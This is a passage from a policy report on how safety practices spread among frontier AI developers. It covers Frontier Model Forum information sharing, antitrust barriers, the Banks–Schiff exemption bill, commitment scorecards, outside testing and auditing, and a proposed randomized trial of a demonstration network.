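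Felstead notes that the companies tested only models they had already released. This made the exercise easier to arrange, because anyone could already pay to use those models and the tester saw few secrets. But it meant the tests came too late to affect the models' release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would show a competitor what was coming next.

The companies described the exercise as a pilot, and it is also unclear whether they have repeated it. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) does not report what the three exchanged.

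### What secrecy protects

Developers have several reasons to keep safety work secret. A detailed account of how a company made its model safer can reveal how it trained the model. Test results can show how capable an unreleased model is, and may let a rival guess when it will come out. A description of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves as well as other developers. And if a company tells rivals about a near miss, its message may become evidence in a lawsuit.

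These concerns affect the three types of safety knowledge differently.

| Type of knowledge | What a developer most wants to protect | What developers are known to have exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Security details, and evidence of its own failures | Jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities |
| Practices that take time or money | Release plans, and promises that a court could hold against it | Safety protocols, without public details |
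| Practices that reveal capability | Training methods, and results from unreleased models | Test data on dual-use prompts, and tests of public models |

This broadly fits the prediction that companies will share threat information first. A company can describe a jailbreak without explaining how it trained its model, and fix the weakness before telling anyone. Sharing a dangerous-capability test along with its results reveals more, so companies are likely to share the test more widely than the results.

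Safety practices that delay a release spread slowly because developers fear that a rival will release first, not because of secrecy. Asking rivals to promise to wait can break competition law.

### Which exchanges are legally risky

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

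Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. The risk increases if the companies also share their prices or release dates. Agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models would be riskier still, even if two developers meant to spend the money on safety research.

An agreement to stop or delay development is the hardest case, because it limits what the companies produce. Felstead considers four forms of coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023. In each, developers stop certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

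| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when one fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and fixed tests would help their defence |
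| A law requires the pause | None |

A network can therefore share past practices more easily than it can coordinate future ones. A developer that tells its peers it spent three months testing its last model is demonstrating a practice. If it offers to spend three months testing the next one provided they do the same, it is proposing a deal. Such an offer would do more to stop a race between developers, but it would also worry lawyers the most.

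Good intentions may not be enough to satisfy competition law. According to Just Security, arguments based on public safety do poorly even under the rule of reason, where courts mainly consider effects on competition. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but states, customers and competitors can also sue. Private plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, so if a court found that an illegal agreement had cost customers $100 million, the companies could owe $300 million. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an exchange even if it would probably be legal.

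### How much the law holds back

Distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers, illustrates this caution. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. If a campaign uses accounts at several companies, each company may see only a small part of it. The companies could find the rest by comparing network addresses, patterns of use or coded fingerprints of the prompts.

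Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He added that distillation had helped reduce the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six months.

This is the strongest public evidence that the law prevents useful sharing. It comes from the head of an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption, but it is specific. The members also have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, so if they are not discussing it, lack of interest is probably not the reason. Distillation may be a special case, though, because the obvious response is for several companies to refuse the same customers, which can look like an illegal boycott.

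Other evidence suggests that competition law is less of an obstacle. The Forum's members shared jailbreaks under existing law, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Lehane said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust waiver to work with its two rivals on safety. His statement does not bind a court, and it may have referred only to the less risky kinds of cooperation. Still, after his statement, companies will find it harder to blame competition law whenever they keep something to themselves.

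Rivalry and embarrassment would still discourage sharing even if Congress removed the legal risk. Companies sharing cybersecurity warnings have had antitrust protection since 2015, yet most participants in the government's service contributed nothing. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation between AI companies.

An exemption from competition law would help show which explanation is right. If members soon began working together against distillation, the law had probably been stopping them. If they still kept quiet about their own near misses, the more likely reason would be fear of embarrassment or other lawsuits.

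### Felstead's proposals

Felstead suggests four ways to make cooperation safer for the companies. One is for Congress to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. Companies that notify the government under that law can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, so the $300 million in the example above would fall to $100 million. The law does not protect limits on output, and Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses prompted by a specific danger.

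This protection would suit a planned research project better than an urgent warning, because it applies to people making or carrying out a contract. Just Security argues that AI safety research often moves too fast for formal contracts.

Felstead's second proposal, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, is an exemption for sharing information about AI risks. It would suit a network best, because staff could contact one another without first setting up a joint venture.

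The other two proposals would not need a new law. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead wants the agencies to issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. The old safe harbours would have been of little use to frontier developers. One covered companies that together held no more than 20% of the market, and another required at least three independent rival research efforts.

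A group of developers could also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan. The department may say that it does or does not intend to sue, or it may decline to say. It can change its mind even after a favourable answer, and Just Security notes that these reviews often take months. Neither a review nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### The Banks and Schiff exemption

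In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which follows the second approach. It would let companies exchange information or help one another to deal with certain serious AI risks, including theft or distillation by hostile countries, AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. The help could include staff, software and hardware, so one developer could lend another its engineers to set up a test.

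The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit an AI model in order to reduce those risks. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice in writing beforehand, but would not need its approval. This protection goes well beyond information sharing, and is the part of the bill that might help burdensome practices spread. For example, several developers could agree to give the government longer to examine their models before release, without any falling behind the others.

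The bill includes several safeguards:

- A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a permitted purpose.
- Companies receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for anything else.
- The part that covers information sharing would not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or exchanges of price information.
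- The government could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The ban on boycotts could complicate the response to distillation. Two companies could probably compare suspicious accounts under the bill's information-sharing part. But if they agreed to block the same customers, they might need to rely on its part on limiting AI use and notify the government first.

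The bill deals only with antitrust law. A company that told its rivals about a near miss could still face a lawsuit from someone its model had harmed, and the bill would not protect the company's training methods. The bill would also keep notices of coordinated delays from the public. That may encourage companies to be frank with the government, but it would prevent outsiders from counting the agreements or checking their results.

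Google supports the bill, as do several AI safety groups and conservative think tanks. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argues in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The Law Reform Institute, whose president co-wrote the Just Security article, also supports the bill and advised its sponsors.

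The Trump administration has been hostile to a broader request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building a barrier against competitors. The suspicion is fair, because a slowdown agreed between today's leaders could also protect their lead, especially if they had a say in when a newcomer could release its model.

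This criticism applies much less to sharing jailbreaks. A small developer gains from learning about a weakness in its model, as long as large developers let it into the network.

### Whether the exemption has become law

Reports differ on whether Congress put the exemption into its annual defence bill. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Unlike the Senate bill, his version required companies to notify the FTC of any coordinated delay.

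On 15 September Claims Journal reported, citing an unnamed source, that the Banks and Schiff bill was now part of the defence bill. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The headline's "sought to add" is a weaker claim than either account. A provision can also be dropped when the two chambers combine their versions of a bill, and in mid-October the versions were still separate. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

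The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It was still a bill then, so any exemption in it was not yet law. The September reports do not show whether this version kept the exemption. Until the final law settles the matter, developers have to plan their exchanges under the existing rules.

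### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set up a body that would do more than the Forum. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by the news site The Information that the three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

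The model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body for AI in July, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). He argued that new frontier models should have to meet a common standard.

FINRA has two advantages that the planned authority would lack. It answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading. Stan reports that the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new authority's enforcement powers are still unclear.

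Supporters can reasonably argue that a private body is quicker to create than a federal one, and that its founders know how to test advanced models. Common standards would also make developers easier to compare, whereas the Forum's confidential exchanges do not. If the authority published which companies had passed an independent audit, customers and insurers could start to require such audits.

Critics doubt that AI companies will regulate themselves strictly. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised leaving regulation to the developers. ARI, an American advocacy group, had argued earlier in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but wants the government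 to set standards that every developer has to follow.

The critics have a strong point about enforcement. Compulsory audits of management systems did not detectably cut emissions in the American chemical industry. An auditor of AI companies would need to see the tests themselves, including tests of unreleased models, and be free to publish unfavorable findings. Companies would have to reveal more than they ever have to the Forum, but to an auditor rather than a competitor.

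The authority would also have to be careful about competition law. The 1993 research act gives some protection to organisations that develop standards, but it may not protect one that delays its members' releases or shuts out their rivals. Three large companies could write standards that only a large company can afford to meet. Including smaller developers from the start would reduce that danger and let the authority teach its tests to the companies least able to design their own.

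## What the public record shows about the spread of practices among AI developers

Outsiders cannot see what the Frontier Model Forum's members show one another, but they can read the policies, test reports and promises that AI companies publish. Several research groups have scored these documents, and the scores show which companies claim to follow a practice. The documents' publication dates help show what might have prompted those claims.

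### Promises to the White House

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to let outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks and to protect their model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They counted an indicator as met only if they found evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

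The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most (83%) and Apple the fewest (13%). Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own.

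The six members of the Frontier Model Forum received the six highest scores. There are 16!/(6! × 10!) = 8,008 ways to choose six of the 16 companies, so if the Forum had picked its members at random, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 8,008.

But the Forum selected large companies at or near the frontier, which have more safety staff and get more public attention than most other signatories. Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and all six Forum members were among the seven that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. If one of those seven had been left out of the Forum by chance, it would have been the lowest scorer one time in seven, so that outcome is not very surprising.

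The scoring also gave members a small advantage. Three of the 30 indicators covered whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it had a forum for doing so, and whether that forum shared information on risks. Belonging to the Forum could help with all three, which together were worth 10 percentage points.

Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show whether Forum members improved faster or were already ahead. The Forum's information-sharing agreement cannot explain their lead, because members signed it three months after the study period ended.

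### How far the best commitments have spread

The public record is more detailed for safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 on 65 criteria. Many of the criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

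The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Imagined company | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
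| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Measuring risks against limits | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap between 18% and 54% roughly measures how far existing practices still have to spread, because every commitment in it already exists at one company and is missing or weaker at others. No company has made the commitments that account for the gap between 54% and 100%, so a network would have nothing to demonstrate there. For example, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

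The widest gap is in decisions and oversight, and secrecy does not explain it well. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25%, and the typical company scored zero. Anthropic's description of the job is public, and a rival could create a similar post without knowing how Anthropic trains its models. If companies know about a practice and still don't adopt it, demonstrating it again will probably not help much.

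The size of the gap also suggests that companies tend to do well on the same criteria. If each company fully met a random 18% of the criteria, regardless of what the others did, at least one of the twelve would meet about 91% of all the criteria (1 − 0.82¹²), and the imagined company would score far more than 54%. This comparison is rough because the real scores include many partial marks. The companies may have copied one another, worked from the same government outline, or all started with the easiest commitments.

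These figures have limits as a measure of diffusion. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality. The imagined company's score uses the highest mark for each criterion, so one generous mark can raise it. If one developer invented a better practice, that score would rise and the median would not, so the gap would widen even though no developer had become less safe. Researchers could avoid this last problem by tracking a fixed list of practices over several years.

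### Pledges that depend on rivals

Lower standards can spread too. In some early frameworks, developers promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own if necessary, but version 3.0 of its policy commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently.

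A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a careful company that stops while the others continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone much safer. In the payoff example from game theory, testing was a good choice only when the rival was likely to test as well. A company that makes a conditional pledge puts that reasoning in writing, which may be more honest than making an absolute pledge it would break under pressure.

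Each company can use another's lower standard to justify lowering its own. Stelling and colleagues found that under several frameworks, developers measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk already on the market. After eight such releases, the total risk could be more than double its starting level (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though every company had followed its own policy.

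Conditional pledges could in principle produce a joint pause, if every company promised to pause when the others did. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms outsiders can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

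All four companies that weakened their pledges belong to the Forum. This does not show that the Forum caused the change, since these companies also face the strongest competition. Anyone who credits the Forum with its members' high scores would, by the same reasoning, have to blame it for the weakened pledges.

### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. The table also gives each company's previous grade, from winter 2025.

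| Company | Forum member | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F |

The Forum's members again took the top places. Of the companies graded twice, the only one that improved was a member, and three of the four whose grades fell were non-members. The laggards seem to be falling further behind, at least in what they make public.

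The grade changes are weak evidence that Forum membership helps. Meta had been a member since 2024, so its rise did not coincide with joining. The new edition also added two indicators, on military use and on companies' handling of serious incidents, which may have changed some grades even where safety practices stayed the same. xAI had answered the Institute's survey before but did not this time, so the graders had less information about it.

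The Institute is also not neutral. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could follow excellent safety practices and still disagree with that statement. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently.

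### When companies published their frameworks

Researchers studying diffusion need to know when each company adopted a practice and what else was happening at the time. Governments have given AI developers several reasons to act since 2024.

| Date | Event | What it asked of developers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025 |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, let qualified outsiders assess models |
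| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Publish a framework and report how far outsiders helped to evaluate each new model |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Strengthen internal controls and accept independent audits |
| 31 December 2026 | First deadline under the accord | Hire an external auditor |

The Seoul commitments and the accord are voluntary. SB 53 is law and binds only large frontier developers. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory.

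Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind released its own in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. All three companies belonged to the Forum and acted before the Seoul promise existed, so peer influence is most plausible in this period. But they could also have been reacting to the same public concern about AI.

Naver and Magic, neither of them in the Forum, published frameworks later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, though xAI called its version a draft. Microsoft was a founding member of the Forum, Amazon and Meta were newer members, and the other three had never joined. These different histories with the Forum had no visible effect on the timing, which coincided with the Seoul deadline that month.

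The deadline probably explains the timing of these companies' frameworks better than their content. Companies that published later could read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and may have borrowed the idea of setting a danger threshold and naming the safeguards required for a model that crosses it. That would be diffusion between peers, but it would have required only a public document, not a demonstration network.

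Membership is still associated with keeping the Seoul promise. Twenty companies made the promise, including all twelve that had frameworks by December 2025. Those twelve included all six Forum members but only six of the other 14 signatories. If the twelve had been chosen at random from the twenty, the chance of including all six members would have been about 1 in 42. Again, the members were mostly larger and closer to the frontier than the other signatories, and had more to lose from breaking a public promise.

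The EU code and SB 53 came too late to explain why any of the twelve published a first framework, but they may well explain later revisions. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers updated or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a vague framework runs less risk of a fine, so the law could encourage more companies to publish frameworks while discouraging precise commitments.

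Any framework that a large developer publishes in California from now on is poor evidence of voluntary diffusion. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

### How outside testing spread

Pre-release testing by outsiders predates the Forum. The evaluation group now called METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023, four months before the Forum existed. In July 2023 the first White House signatories, including Google and Meta, also promised external testing. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore did not learn the practice from the Forum, although its members may have helped one another improve it.

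The Future of Life Institute found that, by June 2026, four of the nine companies in the index followed the practice for their main model.

| Company | Outside testing of the model before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | British and American government institutes, and several private groups |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
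| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and several others |
| xAI | None specified |
| Z.ai | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public mention |

A yes in this table can mean different things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave a tester at most about three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI said outsiders finished their tests after its own staff were already using the model widely, while Meta's testers finished before that stage. The order matters if a model could do serious damage inside the company. Developers also often pay the testers and make the final decision about what appears in their own reports.

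None of the nine companies had hired an outsider to check whether its own safety tests were accurate and well designed. Outside testing has therefore spread further than this kind of check, which is its most demanding form.

Outside testers may also spread good methods. Apollo Research has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Irregular and SecureBio have each worked for OpenAI and Meta. A tester that learns how to uncover a hidden ability in one company's model can use that skill at the next, much as NIATx coaches told clinics what had worked elsewhere. Methods can spread this way without a company showing its secrets to a competitor, and they could still do so if the Forum closed. The Forum may therefore not account for all the similarities between its members' tests.

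#### Governments as testers

Governments have also become directly involved. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government had asked for time to assess what it could do. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because they could carry out cyberattacks. Testing done at a government's request provides little evidence about peer influence.

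The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether companies were following the framework, or tell whether a company had adopted a practice on its own or because officials had asked for it.

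#### The auditor deadline

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

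The accord had no dates at first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the companies now had until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by the same date, each company must form an internal team to monitor its models and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract.

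The accord's signatories and the Forum's members are different groups, which allows a small natural comparison. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

| | Signed the accord | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Non-members | Nvidia, SpaceXAI | Mistral and the Chinese developers, among others |

If Nvidia and SpaceXAI hire auditors in the next few months and Amazon and Microsoft do not, the accord is probably the reason. If Amazon and Microsoft hire auditors without having promised to, that would suggest peer influence. With only two companies in each group, either result would be weak evidence at best. The comparison will also become less useful over time because Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

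Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under the strictest, the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models inside the companies. If one of these bills passes, outside testing will spread to companies that would never have volunteered, and researchers will lose most of their chance to learn whether a voluntary network could have persuaded them.

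### Which developers lag behind

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are the clearest laggards in the July 2026 grades, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are slightly ahead of them. None of the five belongs to the Forum. They lag in different ways, so the same demonstration would not help all of them.

xAI has a framework, but the index's reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about release. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Before xAI could learn much from a rival's safety staff, it would need some of its own to send to the meeting. It has signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, which suggests that it is willing to make public promises. As with late joiners in other industries, a signature does not show what happens afterwards.

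Mistral and Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, but by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, neither had published a framework. Mistral also signed the EU code, which requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so it may have one that isn't public. The reviewers were concerned that Mistral's leaders play down severe risks, so lack of know-how may not be the main obstacle.

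DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks either. Like Z.ai, they work under binding Chinese rules and often answer to officials instead of publishing voluntary policies, so Western indexes may underestimate what all three companies do. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this problem, but the reviewers still gave the companies low grades and criticised them for leaving severe risks to the government. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and has some procedures for responding to incidents, while Alibaba Cloud reports more openly than its Chinese peers on how its models misbehave.

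Several of these laggards release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of these models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, monitor how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

Many safety practices at Anthropic or OpenAI depend on running the model on the company's own computers. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is of little use if the user can delete it. Open-weight developers need other practices, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or retraining a model to cause harm before release to see how dangerous it could become. A network made up mainly of closed-model companies may have few such practices to show open-weight developers. Companies that have released open weights, such as Meta, would make more useful demonstrators.

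Legal and political barriers add to the difficulty. American companies may hesitate to share details of cyber or biological tests with Chinese competitors, especially when they accuse some Chinese developers of copying their models.

### What a better study would need

Researchers could learn a lot more if they recorded when each company adopted each practice. They would need to define "external testing" more precisely, for example as giving an outside team at least ten working days with the final version of a model before release and allowing it to publish its findings. They would note the first model that met this definition and check every later one, because a company may invite testers once and then stop.

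The reports that SB 53 requires could provide part of this record. Large frontier developers must describe the role of outside evaluators whether or not they belong to the Forum, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison using American factories' pollution reports.

Someone would also need to verify what companies did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders usually get access to private information through individual contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, where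 auditors could increasingly rule out deception by the company.

The second level would probably be enough to study diffusion. An auditor could ask the testers when they got access, compare their answers with the company's logs, and interview some staff. In Nanchang, researchers checked managers' claims by asking one worker at each firm. An auditor who asks every company the same 20 questions would produce more useful data for this purpose than one who writes a long report on a single company.

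Third, non-members need to join at different times. The Forum's planned pilot with non-members could allow this if its organisers drew lots to decide who joins first. If twelve developers agreed to take part, with six joining now and six a year later, there would be only 924 ways to divide them.

Suppose that, after a year, five of the six early entrants have adopted outside testing, compared with one of the six still waiting. If the network had no effect, 37 of the 924 ways to divide the twelve developers into early and waiting groups, or 4%, would give the early group a lead at least this large. That is just under the conventional limit of 5%. If the result were four against two, the figure would be 262 of the 924, or 28%, and the researchers could conclude very little.

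A trial of twelve companies would probably miss even a large effect. If the network raised each company's chance of adopting the practice within a year from 30% to 70%, the result would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about one time in four. Admitting the companies to the network four at a time would increase the number of possible arrangements to 34,650 and give researchers more comparisons, but the evidence would still come from the same twelve companies.

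Organisers could learn more from those twelve companies by also randomising the practices. If they drew lots separately for each of ten practices, every company would see some demonstrations early and others late, so one well-run company would bias the comparison less. Researchers should compare companies by when they were offered a demonstration, whether or not the companies attended.

Leakage would be hard to prevent because staff change jobs and companies publish some of their methods, so the auditor should ask where each company learned a practice. The organisers would also have to send urgent warnings to every company, since no result would justify hiding a known attack from half of them for a year. The trial would suit practices whose benefits are uncertain and where a delay of a few months would do little harm, such as a new way of reviewing near misses.
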